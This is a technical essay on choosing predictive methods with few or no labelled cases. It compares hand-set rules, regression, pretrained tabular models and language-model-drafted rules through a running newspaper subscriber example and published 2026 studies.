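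That floor of 83% is a modest improvement on tossing a coin, which already yields 71% of the maximum when *p* is 0.7. One example closes two fifths of the gap between guessing and the maximum, and three examples close a little under three fifths. It takes more than 20 to come within one percentage point of the maximum. Informative examples can also be rare. In the German cities task, being the national capital separates only 2% of pairs, so a learner would need about 50 random pairs to see one. A rule's author who already knows that capitals tend to be large doesn't need those examples.

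By the same reasoning, the order of two cues also takes few examples to learn. Suppose one cue is right 80% of the time and another 60%, and their directions are known. After one example on which both cues make a prediction, the better cue comes first with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6. The expected accuracy is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.72, which is 90% of what the better cue achieves. Şimşek and Buckmann report a worst case of 91% for any two cues after three examples. Cues of similar accuracy are hard to rank, but putting them in the wrong order reduces accuracy only slightly.

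### Results on real data

Şimşek and Buckmann also compared tallying, take-the-best and a single-cue rule with logistic regression and CART, a standard method for building decision trees. They used 63 real data sets, on subjects from ecology to sport, with between 13 and 601 objects each. The task was to say which of two objects has the higher value on some outcome.

In one test, the training set grew by one pair at a time, and no object appeared in more than one pair. Tallying was generally the most accurate method when there were very few training pairs, but other methods overtook it as the number grew. In another test, the methods trained on half of the objects in each data set and predicted every pair in the other half. Logistic regression was right in 74.7% of pairs on average, CART in 74.6%, take-the-best in 74.3%, the single-cue rule in 73.4% and tallying in 72.5%. Tallying fell from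 first to last because it learns only the direction of each cue from the data. This keeps its variance low, but it can't learn that one cue is better than another, however much data it has.

The single-cue rule did remarkably well for a rule that uses only one cue, partly because two objects seldom tie on a numerical cue. When a numerical cue comes first, take-the-best decides nearly every case on that cue, so it behaves almost like a single-cue rule.

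All the simple rules in this study are learned models, because the researchers fitted the cue directions to the training pairs, along with the cue order for take-the-best and the choice of cue for the single-cue rule. So the study compares models that fit a few choices with models that fit more. A tally with every direction set correctly by hand would have needed no training pairs to reach the level that the fitted tally approached gradually. If several of the hand-set directions had been wrong, the tally would have stayed below that level however much training data there was.

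Woike, Hoffrage and Hertwig (2012), in *Estimating Quantities*, found a similar crossing when the task was to estimate an amount instead of choosing between two options. They tested models on 99 data sets, including a simple rule called Zig-QEst that checks one yes-or-no cue at a time, alternating between picking out unusually low cases and unusually high ones. Zig-QEst and a type of neural network predicted best when half of each data set was used for training, but linear regression predicted best when three quarters was used. The network's advantage over Zig-QEst tended to be larger in data sets with more cases and smaller in those with more cues, as the crossing formula would suggest, though the correlations were modest (0.32 and −0.24). The network's one adjustable setting was also kept at the same value throughout, so the network did not perform as well as it could have.

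### When a simple rule loses nothing

A hand-set rule has no variance, so its success depends on its bias, which some patterns of cues keep small. Şimşek (2013), in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, examines when a simple rule makes the same choice as a weighted sum of all the cues. The analysis assumes that the rule uses the same cue directions as the weighted sum and, if it needs a cue order, the same order.

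The easiest case is *dominance*, where one option is at least as good as the other on every cue and better on at least one. Among the newspaper's subscribers, Ben shows both of Chloe's signs of cancelling and has also complained, so he is the greater risk under any positive weights. Take-the-best would also rank him above Chloe, whatever the order of the cues.

*Cumulative dominance* also requires knowing which cues matter more, but not by how much. Şimşek illustrates it with two piles of coins. The first has six one-dollar coins, four fifty-cent coins and two ten-cent coins, and the second has three, five and one. The first pile does not dominate the second, because it has fewer fifty-cent coins. But its running total of coins, counted from the most valuable type down, is always higher: 6 against 3, then 10 against 8, then 12 against 9. The first pile must therefore be worth more, whatever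 the coins' exact values, as long as the order of those values stays the same.

Finally, yes-or-no cues can have *noncompensatory* weights, Şimşek's term for weights that each exceed the sum of all the later ones. The newspaper's weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 points have this property, which is why its score agreed with take-the-best.

Şimşek measured how common these patterns are by fitting linear rules to 51 real data sets. On average, 25% of pairs showed dominance and 58% showed cumulative dominance. Splitting numerical cues at the median to make them yes-or-no cues raised these shares to 51% and 87%. Noncompensatory weights were much rarer, appearing in an average of 17% of the linear rules fitted to yes-or-no cues across data sets. Even so, the first cue that separated two options led to the same choice as the full linear rule in 93% of pairs, because the later cues usually agreed with it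 or were too weak to reverse it.

As a result, a rule that used one cue at a time was on average 97.6% as accurate as the linear rule on yes-or-no cues and 93.5% as accurate on the original numbers. Part of the close match on yes-or-no cues arose because converting the cues to yes-or-no values lowered the linear rule's own accuracy from 79% to 74%. Despite these averages, the one-cue-at-a-time rule failed badly on some data sets, including one where it was only about half as accurate as the linear rule.

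Correlated cues also help. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5 instead of zero, the correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y rises from 0.80 to 0.93, so the choice of weights matters even less. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite early findings that tallying does well when the cues are correlated, when there are at most ten cases per cue, and when the best linear formula explains no more than half of the variation in the outcome. Take-the-best benefits from correlated cues because stopping after the first cue loses little if the second mostly repeats it.

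A rule that has to learn its cue order from data can lose even when the pattern of the cues favours it. Gigerenzer and Brighton showed this by comparing take-the-best with a "greedy" variant in two artificial settings. After choosing the first cue, the greedy variant ranks the remaining ones only on the pairs that are still undecided. In the first setting, the cues were uncorrelated and their usefulness fell off steeply, which is supposed to be ideal for take-the-best. Take-the-best had no bias there, but the greedy variant still predicted better. In the second setting, the cues were closely related to one another, and take-the-best predicted better. Nearly all of the difference in both settings came from variance. Someone who already knows a good cue order avoids this problem and mainly has to check the pattern of the cues.

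### The less-is-more argument

Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that beyond some point, more information or computation makes predictions worse, so a simple rule can be the better choice even if gathering information and computing take no time or effort. This is a stronger claim than the common defence of rules of thumb, which is that they save time and effort in exchange for a little accuracy.

Gigerenzer and Brighton's main evidence comes from 20 data sets on which Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein had compared tallying, take-the-best and multiple regression. One task was to say which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Regression fitted the training data best, but both simple rules were more accurate on new cases, and take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues, compared with 7.7 for the other two methods. Gigerenzer and Brighton also returned to the German cities, this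 time testing on cities held back from training. Take-the-best beat a linear classifier, a nearest-neighbour method and two procedures for growing decision trees, whatever the size of the training set. In an earlier study, the complex methods did better with large training sets, but the test cases included the cities used for training, which favours methods that overfit.

Gigerenzer and Brighton attribute these results to variance. The more complex methods estimate how the cues depend on one another, and with few cases they estimate it badly. Take-the-best skips this step, which Gigerenzer and Brighton describe as a bet that often succeeds but can fail.

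One of their examples uses a rule that is set by hand, the 1/N rule, which divides money equally among N funds. Optimising a portfolio of 25 funds instead requires estimating 25 average returns and 325 variances and covariances. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal tested 1/N against 14 optimising models on seven investment problems, giving the models ten years of stock data to predict each following month. The 1/N rule ranked first of the 15 on the certainty equivalent, a measure of risk-adjusted return, and fifth on the Sharpe ratio, which divides extra return by risk. None of the 14 models consistently earned better returns than 1/N.

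### Stronger rivals

One objection is that the losing methods were poor ones. Ordinary regression does nothing to limit variance, and most practitioners with few cases would use a *regularised* regression, which penalises large weights and so adds some bias but reduces variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton themselves mention this method as another case where adding bias improves predictions. If it works for the same reason as take-the-best, the argument from variance supports restraining a model, and discarding information is only one way to do that.

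The 63-data-set study, *Learning From Small Samples*, faced this objection before publication. In the reviews published by the machine-learning conference NIPS, one reviewer complained that plain logistic regression was not a powerful rival and that CART might have been poorly tuned. Şimşek and Buckmann replied that CART did adjust the size of its trees to each data set. They also reran the comparison with a linear support vector machine, tuning its settings on held-back parts of the training data. Averaged over the data sets, tallying did beat the tuned support vector machine, but only with seven or fewer training pairs. Take-the-best was level with it or slightly worse at most sample sizes.

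Simple rules do better in later comparisons. *Decision Heuristics for Comparison* (2017) tested them against methods including random forests on 56 data sets. On average, the simple rules were only a few percentage points behind the best method, and in many data sets they led for at least part of the learning curve. In *Simple Regression Models* (2017), which used 60 data sets, equal-weights regression and other simple models routinely beat state-of-the-art regression, especially with small training sets. At least one simple model did well on nearly every data set, but none did well on all 60. This makes the result less useful to someone with no labels, who has to pick the right simple model in advance.

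### Simple rules as extreme priors

*Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) challenges the less-is-more argument. It shows mathematically that tallying and take-the-best are extreme versions of regression, and that less extreme versions predict better.

A Bayesian regression starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes which weights are plausible before any data arrive. The data then shift the weights away from the prior. *Ridge regression*, a common regularised method, corresponds to a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. It chooses the weights *w* that minimise

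(squared error on the training data) + θ × (sum of the squared weights).

If θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. A larger θ corresponds to a narrower prior, which pulls the weights harder towards zero.

To obtain tallying, Parpart and colleagues assume that the direction of every cue is known, so they keep only the half of each bell curve with the right sign. As the width of the curve, η, shrinks, the data have less influence, and the average of every weight approaches the average of its half-curve, η × √(2/π), or about 0.8η. The weights become tiny but equal. A choice between two options depends only on the sign of the weighted sum, so the weights' common size makes no difference and the regression makes the same choices as a tally.

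Take-the-best requires a different prior, which suppresses what the model learns about correlations between cues. As this prior gets stronger, the weight of each cue depends more on how well that cue alone predicts the outcome. If the decision then follows the cue with the strongest signal, the model makes the same choices as take-the-best.

Parpart and colleagues ran these models on the same 20 data sets that Gigerenzer and Brighton rely on, with 10, 20 or 115 training pairs. When the models had to learn the cue directions, they reproduced the less-is-more effect. With 10 and 20 training pairs, take-the-best beat ordinary regression in 18 of the 20 data sets, and tallying beat it in 11. The advantage could disappear with more data. In a house-price task with ten cues, take-the-best led after 20 training pairs, but regression led after 100. In all 20 data sets, a prior of medium strength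 did better than either extreme.

In the newspaper example, averaging the two methods' predictions gives a lower avoidable error than using either method alone. With 15 labelled subscribers, the editor's formula has a squared bias of 20 and the regression has a variance of 40. Averaging halves each method's contribution to the error, which divides the squared bias and the variance by four. The avoidable error is then 20/4 + 40/4 = 15. With 45 subscribers, the regression's variance falls to 10 and the avoidable error of the average is 20/4 + 10/4 = 7.5, again lower than for either method. A simple average is more accurate than both methods when the larger of the two error terms is less than three times the smaller.

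This result undermines the claim that ignoring information is best in itself. It is a weaker argument against using simple rules in practice, because Parpart and colleagues found the best prior by trying about 20 strengths and comparing their accuracy on test pairs, which someone with only ten labelled pairs cannot do. The best strength stayed roughly the same as the training set grew, but it could differ between data sets.

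Their results also show that regression beats tallying at every training size, even with ten pairs, when the models are given the correct cue directions. Regression's main weakness with few cases seems to be that it gets some directions wrong, which explains much of tallying's early advantage. An author who knows the directions can correct this and still use weights. With no labelled pairs, though, the model has only its prior, which treats every cue alike, so it makes the same choices as a hand-set tally however strong or weak the prior is.

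## What to launch when there are few or no labelled cases

The online newspaper has to decide which subscribers to call on day eight, three weeks before it knows which of its first subscribers will last the month. It therefore has to launch with a method that needs no labels. It can use more methods as labels come in, because some cannot run without labels and others have too much variance to predict well from only a few.

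| Labels from the new setting | Methods that can run | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | Hand-set rule; average or popularity default; language model; forecaster, if there is a past series | The hand-set rule if someone knows the cues' directions, otherwise the default |
| About ten | Also a pretrained tabular model | The same rule, with the labels as a check for gross errors |
| About a hundred | Also regularised regression and small fitted scores | A pretrained tabular model or regression, if it beats the rule on new cases |
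| Thousands | Also tuned boosted trees and neural networks | Whichever wins a fair test |

The boundaries between the rows are rough, because a fitted model needs more labels to overtake a good hand-set rule than a poor one.

### Launching with no labels

The simplest thing to launch is a default that predicts the same probability for everyone. If comparable newspapers lose 20% of new subscribers in the first month, the default predicts 20% for each subscriber. Because every subscriber gets the same score, the default doesn't help in choosing whom to call and its AUROC is 0.5, but its probabilities can be hard to improve on.

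Suppose that half of the subscribers show some sign of leaving and 30% of them cancel, while 10% of the others do. Predicting 20% for everyone gives an average Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better, and predicting the exact rates of 30% and 10% gives 0.15. Predicting 80% and 10% gives 0.275, so exaggerating a real difference does much more damage here than ignoring it.

For recommendations, the equivalent default is to show every new user the most popular items. This needs no data about the new user, but it does need data about other users, so a service with no users yet has to rely on an editor's picks.

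An invented example shows when a personal guess is better than popularity. Say 60% of the newspaper's readers are football fans. Fans click on a match report 30% of the time and on a budget story 5% of the time. Other readers click on the match report 5% of the time and on the budget story 25% of the time. Showing everyone the match report gets clicks from 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20% of readers. If the newspaper guesses each reader's group correctly with probability *a* and shows the matching story, the click rate is

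0.05 + 0.23 × *a*,

which exceeds 20% only if *a* is above 65%. A question at sign-up ("Do you follow football?") would probably clear that bar, and it is a hand-set rule with one cue. A guess from the reader's postcode might not.

The newspaper could also describe each subscriber to a language model and ask how likely that person is to cancel. Such models are trained on text that includes much about why customers leave, so the model may correctly judge which cues make cancelling more or less likely, much as an editor would. Its probabilities are less trustworthy because they aren't calibrated to this newspaper's cancellation rate. A cautious newspaper would use them only to rank subscribers, then call as many from the top of the list as staff have time for.

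*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) cites earlier clinical studies that found language models lacking in robustness, calibration and adherence to guidelines when they made decisions on their own. In the paper's own test closest to the no-label case, a language model wrote hospital checklists without the usual checks of each rule against patient data. The mean AUROC over eight tasks was 0.59, compared with 0.71 with the checks and 0.5 for random guessing. The main experiments used GPT-5, and a newer model might do better.

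*Pretrained forecasters* predict the next values in a series, such as daily sign-ups, without being fitted to that series. *TabPFN-3* (Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues, 2026) reports that a forecasting version of its model ranks second on fev-bench, a forecasting benchmark. *TabPFN-3.5* (Prior Labs, 2026) reports that the general model that succeeded TabPFN-3 beats that forecasting version with no extra training on time series.

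A forecaster still needs past values of the series, and on launch day the newspaper has none. After two weeks it has 14 daily figures. A natural baseline at that point is a hand-set rule that predicts the same number of sign-ups as on the same weekday the week before. The newspaper learns each day's actual count regardless of what it predicted, so the staff can run both methods side by side and compare their mean absolute errors within a month or two.

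### Labels from somewhere else

When a new setting has no labelled cases, a checklist fitted to labels from a similar setting may do better than established rules. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues fitted a checklist to British patients with cystic fibrosis, a lung disease, and tested it on Canadian patients. It had a higher AUROC than the usual guidelines for lung transplants, and also than a common single-cue rule that flags anyone whose FEV₁, the amount of air a person can force out in one second, is below 30% of the predicted value. For the comparison, the researchers recalibrated the guidelines' thresholds on the same British data but left the rules otherwise unchanged.

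Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, gave pretrained tabular models labelled rows from one population and measured how much worse they predicted outcomes in another. AUROC fell by between 0.003 and 0.060, depending on how the populations differed. The drop was smallest for predicting voter turnout in the American South from voters elsewhere in the country, and largest for predicting high lead levels in children's blood, where the two populations differed in household poverty. The study included no hand-set rules, so it doesn't show whether a rule's performance would have dropped less.

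A newspaper that expands abroad can partly check whether the new country resembles the old one by comparing how often each cue occurs in both, but without labels it can't check whether a complaint precedes cancellation equally often. If staff have reason to doubt that it does, for instance because cancelling requires a phone call in one country and a click in the other, a hand-set rule that reflects local facts is the safer choice.

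### How a pretrained tabular model predicts from ten labels

Ten labels are enough to catch a rule that is badly wrong. A rule that is right 70% of the time gets three or fewer out of ten cases right only about 1% of the time, so a result that bad suggests someone has reversed a cue. Ten labels are too few to distinguish 70% accuracy from 60%, or to fit most models from scratch.

A pretrained tabular model can use a small number of labelled cases because its developers have done nearly all of the fitting in advance. *Introducing TabFM* (Kong and Das, 2026) describes how Google's model, TabFM, does this. The developers generate hundreds of millions of synthetic tables with *structural causal models*, which compute some columns from others through randomly chosen functions. They then train a network to predict the missing outcomes in these tables. A newspaper gives the trained network one table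 containing both its labelled subscribers and the new ones. The network compares columns with columns and rows with rows, compresses each row into a list of numbers, and predicts the new subscribers' outcomes from the compressed rows. This takes one pass through the network and doesn't change its weights.

Google calls this "zero-shot" prediction, meaning that the user does not fit a model. The table must still contain labelled rows.

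The calculation that such a network approximates is an average over the kinds of table that could have produced the labelled rows:

P(outcome | new case, labelled rows) = Σ P(outcome | new case, kind of table) × P(kind of table | labelled rows).

Suppose training used only two kinds of table, in equal numbers. In the first, 60% of idle subscribers and 20% of active ones cancel. In the second, the rates are swapped. With no labelled rows, the prediction for every subscriber is the average, 40%. Now add one idle subscriber who cancelled and one active subscriber who stayed. The first kind of table produces this pair with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and the second with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the first kind is now six times as likely. The prediction becomes 54% for a new idle subscriber and 26% for a new active one. With two idle subscribers who cancelled and two active ones who stayed,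 the predictions become 59% and 21%.

The mix of synthetic tables thus serves the same purpose as the prior in a Bayesian regression. Pretraining supplies this prior, so the user needs no labelled test pairs to find a good one, but the columns of a synthetic table have no real-world meaning. In the example, the average starts at 40% for everyone because idleness is as likely to be a good sign as a bad one. An editor who already knows that idle subscribers tend to leave has an advantage until the model learns this from the labels.

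### Sixteen labels in a crowd

In *When Does Small Data Work?*, AlOtaibi, Eltahir and AlSubaie (2026) tested pretrained models with very few labels. They were studying crowd safety at the Hajj and Umrah pilgrimages, where labelled data are scarce before each season. They used recordings of crowds in laboratory experiments and at a festival in Lyon as stand-ins for pilgrims.

One task was to classify crowd density as low, medium or high from people's speed and direction of movement. Another was to recognise whether people were in a corridor, at a bottleneck or in two opposing streams (the *flow geometry*). The team dropped a third task, predicting tiredness from wearable sensors, because a model trained on the real labels did only slightly better than one trained on shuffled labels.

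The main comparison was between TabPFN-3 at its default settings and a tuned version of *gradient boosting*, which builds a sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, on the laboratory recordings.

| Labels | Density: TabPFN-3 | Density: tuned boosting | Geometry: TabPFN-3 | Geometry: tuned boosting |
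|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.588 | 0.556 | 0.555 | 0.583 |
| 64 | 0.648 | 0.615 | 0.671 | 0.661 |
| 256 | 0.665 | 0.637 | 0.719 | 0.708 |

TabPFN-3's lead on density was statistically significant at all three sizes, but no difference on geometry was significant at those sizes. With the full data, tuned boosting was significantly better on geometry, by 0.022, while a plain linear model scored 0.683 on density and TabPFN-3 scored 0.678.

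Tuned boosting is a weak baseline at 16 labels because tuning needs data. With the fewest labels, the best decision-tree ensembles scored 0.574 on density, only 0.014 below TabPFN-3. On the noisier festival recordings, a linear model did best with the fewest labels. TabPFN-3 is therefore a good choice for a small, clean table when there is no time for tuning, but its advantage over simpler models is small.

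AlOtaibi and colleagues included a baseline that always predicts the most common class, but no hand-set rule. People slow down as a crowd gets denser, so a crowd manager could have written a density rule with two cut-offs for speed and used it without any labels. The study doesn't show whether such a rule would have scored above 0.588, which is the missing result that would be most useful to someone planning a launch.

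If each label costs money, the choice of which cases to label also matters. *When, Where, How* (2026) compares methods of choosing cases on 20 datasets, using two pretrained models, TabICL and TabPFN. The methods ranked in almost the same order with both models (a rank correlation of 0.94 over the whole labelling process), so a newspaper could probably keep its method if it changed models. With nearly every method, TabPFN scored 0.01 to 0.04 lower than TabICL on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the true labels beyond chance.

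### A hundred labels and more

Four pretrained tabular models stood out in 2026. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives the sizes of three of them, and Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, gives the size of the fourth.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Terms for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | February 2026 | 28 million | Open source |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 53 to 58 million | Non-commercial |
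| TabFM | June 2026 | 1.6 billion | Non-commercial, for research |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 220 million | Non-commercial |

The usual yardstick is TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets that ranks methods by *Elo*, a rating borrowed from chess. A lead of *d* points means an expected share of head-to-head wins of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

*TabICLv2* reports that its untuned model beat a tuned and combined version of an earlier TabPFN. In *TabFM* (2026), Google's model leads TabPFN-3 by 127 points on classification and 189 on predicting amounts, and TabICLv2 ranks below both. Prior Labs then reported that TabPFN-3.5 leads TabFM by 84 points and uses a tenth of the computing time. An 84-point lead means winning about 62% of comparisons, so TabFM would still be the better choice on many tables. Each result comes from the winning model's developers, although the benchmark is public.

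An independent test supports this for tables with a few hundred labels. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (Glomsrud, Bynke and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN with tuned gradient boosting on three chemical properties, two of which had labels for only 500 to 600 compounds. Without any tuning, TabPFN was more accurate on all three.

TabArena is weak evidence about the first weeks after a launch, because its smallest tables have about 700 rows and its training and test cases come from the same population. Prior Labs also reports results on BeyondArena, a benchmark in which some test cases come from a later period or from a group absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. On those parts, tuned neural networks beat TabPFN-3.5, although it matched the best rivals on tables with up to 100,000 rows.

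Licence terms may rule out some models before accuracy is considered. Prior Labs releases the weights of TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-3.5 for non-commercial use only, so a newspaper that sells subscriptions can't simply download and use them. It could use TabICLv2, or the older TabPFN-2, whose licence mainly adds a requirement to credit the source. Prior Labs and Google also run their newer models as online services, but the newspaper would have to send its subscribers' data to those companies.

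### Rules that language models draft

A pretrained tabular model is opaque. A newspaper or hospital that wants a transparent predictor can instead have a language model draft a rule and then revise it against labelled cases, which produces a learned model that people can read.

*Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to diagnosis. A program summarises how each cue relates to the outcome in the training cases. Separately, a language model uses the task description and column names to note which way each cue should point, why, and what cut-off to try. The model then uses the summary and its own notes to draft a rule as a short computer program, either a tree or a point score. In each later round, the model receives some of the training cases that the rule got wrong and makes a small change to the rule. Finally, a program compares all the versions on separate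 *validation cases* and keeps the best. The finished rule runs without the language model.

Xu and colleagues report that the method has its clearest advantage with small samples, including runs with only ten training cases. But each ten-case run also used 1,000 labelled validation cases to choose among versions of the rule, so it used 1,010 labels in total. With only ten validation cases, the choice would have been close to arbitrary, because the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 16 percentage points with ten cases and 1.6 points with 1,000.

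Someone with 1,000 labels can do better by fitting a model to them. The table compares the ten-example rules with logistic regression on two tasks. One is detecting depression from blood measurements in UK Biobank, a large health study, and the other is a prediction task on critical-care patients. In each task, half of the test cases were positive.

| | UK Biobank: accuracy | UK Biobank: F1 | Critical care: accuracy | Critical care: F1 |
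|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted rule, 10 training and 1,000 validation cases | 53.3% | 0.623 | 64.1% | 0.685 |
| Logistic regression, 10 training cases | 55.5% | 0.520 | 57.3% | 0.531 |
| Logistic regression, 1,000 training cases | 61.9% | 0.619 | 75.2% | 0.736 |
| Always "yes" | 50% | 0.667 | 50% | 0.667 |

On UK Biobank, the drafted rule had a clearly higher F1 (0.623) than regression fitted to ten cases, but lower accuracy. Its F1 was high largely because it flagged most people, including 78% of those with depression and 71.5% of those without. Flagging everyone would give an even higher F1, since a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 give 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.667.

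Xu and colleagues recognised this problem in a rival method that always answered "yes", and treated its F1 of 0.667 as a failure. They did not judge their own rule against that score. The best of the seven language-model set-ups they tried with 1,000 training cases reached an F1 of only 0.664 on UK Biobank.

The critical-care result is better. The drafted rule was 64.1% accurate, well above the 58.2% of the best rival trained on ten cases, and its F1 exceeded 0.667. With only one of the two sets of notes, accuracy was 57% to 58%, so the medical knowledge and the data summary seem to have complemented each other. Xu and colleagues report that the language model had not been trained on either dataset, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. None of the ten rivals was a pretrained tabular model, the most obvious competitor at this sample size.

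A hospital that launched a language model's first draft unchanged might find that it flags nearly everyone. In the one case that Xu and colleagues describe in detail, the first version caught about 95% of the positive cases but cleared only about 15% of the negative ones. A hospital can notice this problem without labels by counting how many patients the rule flags. If the draft is a point score, staff can raise the threshold until the number of alarms matches the number of patients they can attend to.

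Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues restrict the language model more tightly. It receives only summary statistics, not individual patients' records, and proposes yes-or-no rules of a few permitted types. A fixed program rejects any rule that predicts poorly on its own or flags mostly the same positive cases as an earlier rule. A second language model removes rules that make no medical sense, and a third assembles a short checklist in which each rule counts for one point. A program then sets the threshold that gives the highest balanced accuracy, which weights accuracy on positive and negative cases equally.

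The finished checklist is a tally of learned cues, each counted equally. Over eight hospital tasks, its mean AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.72 for logistic regression, 0.73 for decision trees and 0.62 for an existing method that selects checklist items from a fixed list. Using equal weights therefore reduced performance very little, in line with Dawes's findings. The no-check version scored 0.59, which suggests that the method depends heavily on data to screen the language model's proposals.

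The cystic fibrosis checklist shows that such a rule can stay close to existing practice. It gives one point for an FEV₁ of 50% or less and another for 30% or less, and two points mean high risk. Any patient below 30% is therefore high-risk on that measure alone, as under the old single-cue rule. The other two items, a steep fall in FEV₁ and long courses of intravenous antibiotics, identify patients the old rule would have missed.

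A newspaper with no labels can use the first half of these methods. A language model can suggest cues, directions and cut-offs, and an editor can remove the ones that make no sense. The second half has to wait until subscribers have cancelled or stayed, and it depends on what the newspaper has recorded.

### What to record from the first day

For every case, the system should store:

- the cues as they stood at the moment of the decision, because later updates may reveal the outcome;
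- the version of the rule, its output and the action that followed;
- the probability with which the system chose that action;
- the outcome and its date, or a note that it is still unknown.

The third item matters even for a fixed rule, because a rule that always takes the same action in the same case leaves gaps in the data. If an online shop blocks an order as suspicious, it never finds out whether the order was fraudulent. This is the problem of *selective labels*, where the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. The researchers who evaluated the bail score faced it too.

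A model trained only on orders that the old rule accepted has no examples of the orders that the rule blocked, and adding more accepted orders doesn't fix this.

A little random variation fills the gap. Suppose the shop's rule blocks 100 out of 1,000 orders, and the shop lets through a random tenth of those 100. Nine of the 900 accepted orders turn out to be fraudulent, and so do two of the ten that it released. Each released order stands for ten blocked ones, so the estimated number of fraudulent orders is 9 + 2 × 10 = 29, or 2.9% of the total. Without the weighting, the figure would be 11 out of 910, or 1.2%. In general, the estimate is

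number of positive cases ≈ Σ *yᵢ* / *πᵢ*, summed over the cases with a known outcome,

where *yᵢ* is 1 for a positive case and 0 otherwise, and *πᵢ* is the probability that the system would let the case's outcome be seen. Here *π* is 1 for accepted orders and 0.1 for the others. Without a record of *π*, nobody can work out the weights later.

Two frauds in ten released orders give only a rough estimate of the fraud rate, so the shop should keep releasing a few blocked orders each week. It can predict the average cost of doing so for a given fraud rate. If a fraud costs 300 euros and blocking an honest order loses 50 euros of profit, then by the cost formula the shop should block an order when the chance of fraud is above 50/350, or 14%. If 20% of the blocked orders are fraudulent, blocking them is correct, and releasing ten costs 200 euros on average. If only 10% are fraudulent, releasing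 ten earns 150 euros on average, and the rule has been losing the shop money.

The newspaper's calls hide outcomes in a different way, because a subscriber who stays after a call might have stayed anyway. To measure the effect of the calls, the staff can leave out a random tenth of the subscribers the rule selects and compare the two groups' cancellation rates. If 60% of the subscribers without a call cancel and 40% of those with one do, the calls persuade one in three would-be cancellers to stay, as the staff assumed earlier. Popularity defaults also need some random selection, because an article that the newspaper never shows can't become popular. Reserving one place on the page for a randomly chosen article gives each one a chance.

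Weighting can't help with cases that have no chance of release, because the formula would divide by zero. Sometimes such cases are unavoidable. For example, no hospital should send home a random tenth of the patients its rule marks for intensive care. It can randomise decisions only for patients close to the threshold, where doctors disagree about the right decision, but it then learns only about those patients. Very small probabilities of release also make the estimate unreliable. If the shop released one blocked order in 100, each fraud among them would count as 100, and a single fraud could distort the estimate for months.

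## How much there is to predict: customers, defendants and life outcomes

More labels help a learned model only up to a point. If two of the newspaper's subscribers have identical records but one cancels and the other stays, any predictor based on those records makes the same prediction for both and gets one wrong. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, call this *irreducible error*. It is the noise in the earlier formula. The rest is *learning error*, the sum of the squared bias and the variance. Better methods and more training cases reduce only learning error, so a more complex model can barely improve on a rule that has little of it.

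For yes-or-no outcomes, the *Bayes error rate* is the smallest share of wrong predictions that any method could achieve with the recorded facts. The highest possible accuracy is 100% minus this rate. The table groups 1,000 invented subscribers by two cues, on the assumption that future subscribers will cancel at the same rates.

| Recorded facts | Subscribers | Cancel | Best prediction | Mistakes |
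|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal off | 100 | 60 | Cancels | 40 |
| Renewal on, idle | 300 | 90 | Stays | 90 |
| Renewal on, reading | 600 | 60 | Stays | 60 |

With these two cues, the best possible predictor makes 190 mistakes, which is an accuracy of 81%. The single-cue rule that looks only at renewal makes the same 190 mistakes, so even a neural network trained on a million subscribers could not beat it using these cues. Predicting that everyone stays is right 79% of the time.

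A rule can reach the ceiling on accuracy and still cost the newspaper more than a less accurate rule. In the earlier example, a miss cost 40 euros and a false alarm 10. Calling only the subscribers with renewal off produces 40 false alarms and 150 misses, which cost 40 × 10 + 150 × 40 = 6,400 euros. Calling the idle subscribers as well raises the number of mistakes from 190 to 310 but lowers their cost to 250 × 10 + 60 × 40 = 4,900 euros. Anyone estimating a ceiling should therefore use the measure that matters for the decision.

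### Estimating the ceiling from matched pairs

With more than a few cues, most groups are too small to give a reliable rate. The staff can instead match each subscriber with another whose record is nearly the same and count how often the two outcomes differ. In a group where a share *q* cancels, two random members differ with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). Across the three groups above, that makes 28.2% of pairs. If *d* is the share of pairs that differ, the Bayes error rate lies between

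(1 − √(1 − 2*d*)) / 2 and *d*,

which here means between 17% and 28%. The true value of 19% is near the lower end.

When the outcome is an amount, such as a grade, the irreducible error is estimated as half the average squared difference within matched pairs. For example, suppose four pairs of pupils with matching school records later get grades of 3.0 and 2.0, 3.5 and 3.5, 2.0 and 3.0, and 4.0 and 3.0. The squared differences are 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the estimate is 0.375. The variance of all eight grades is 0.5. The usual score for such predictions is *R²*, which is 0 for predicting the average for everyone and 1 for perfect prediction. Its ceiling here is 1 − 0.375/0.5 = 0.25, though four pairs are far too few for a reliable estimate.

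Close matches become rare as the number of recorded facts grows, and poor matches make the outcome look noisier than it is. Researchers who study people's movements have a related problem in estimating the limit on prediction accuracy. They long estimated it from how repetitive a person's sequence of places is, as *BER-PEF* (2026) describes. *Equivalence between Time Series Predictability and Bayes Error Rate* (2022) proves that this limit and the Bayes error rate are two forms of the same quantity. On three theoretical models with known limits, estimating the Bayes error rate largely removed the older method's inaccuracy.

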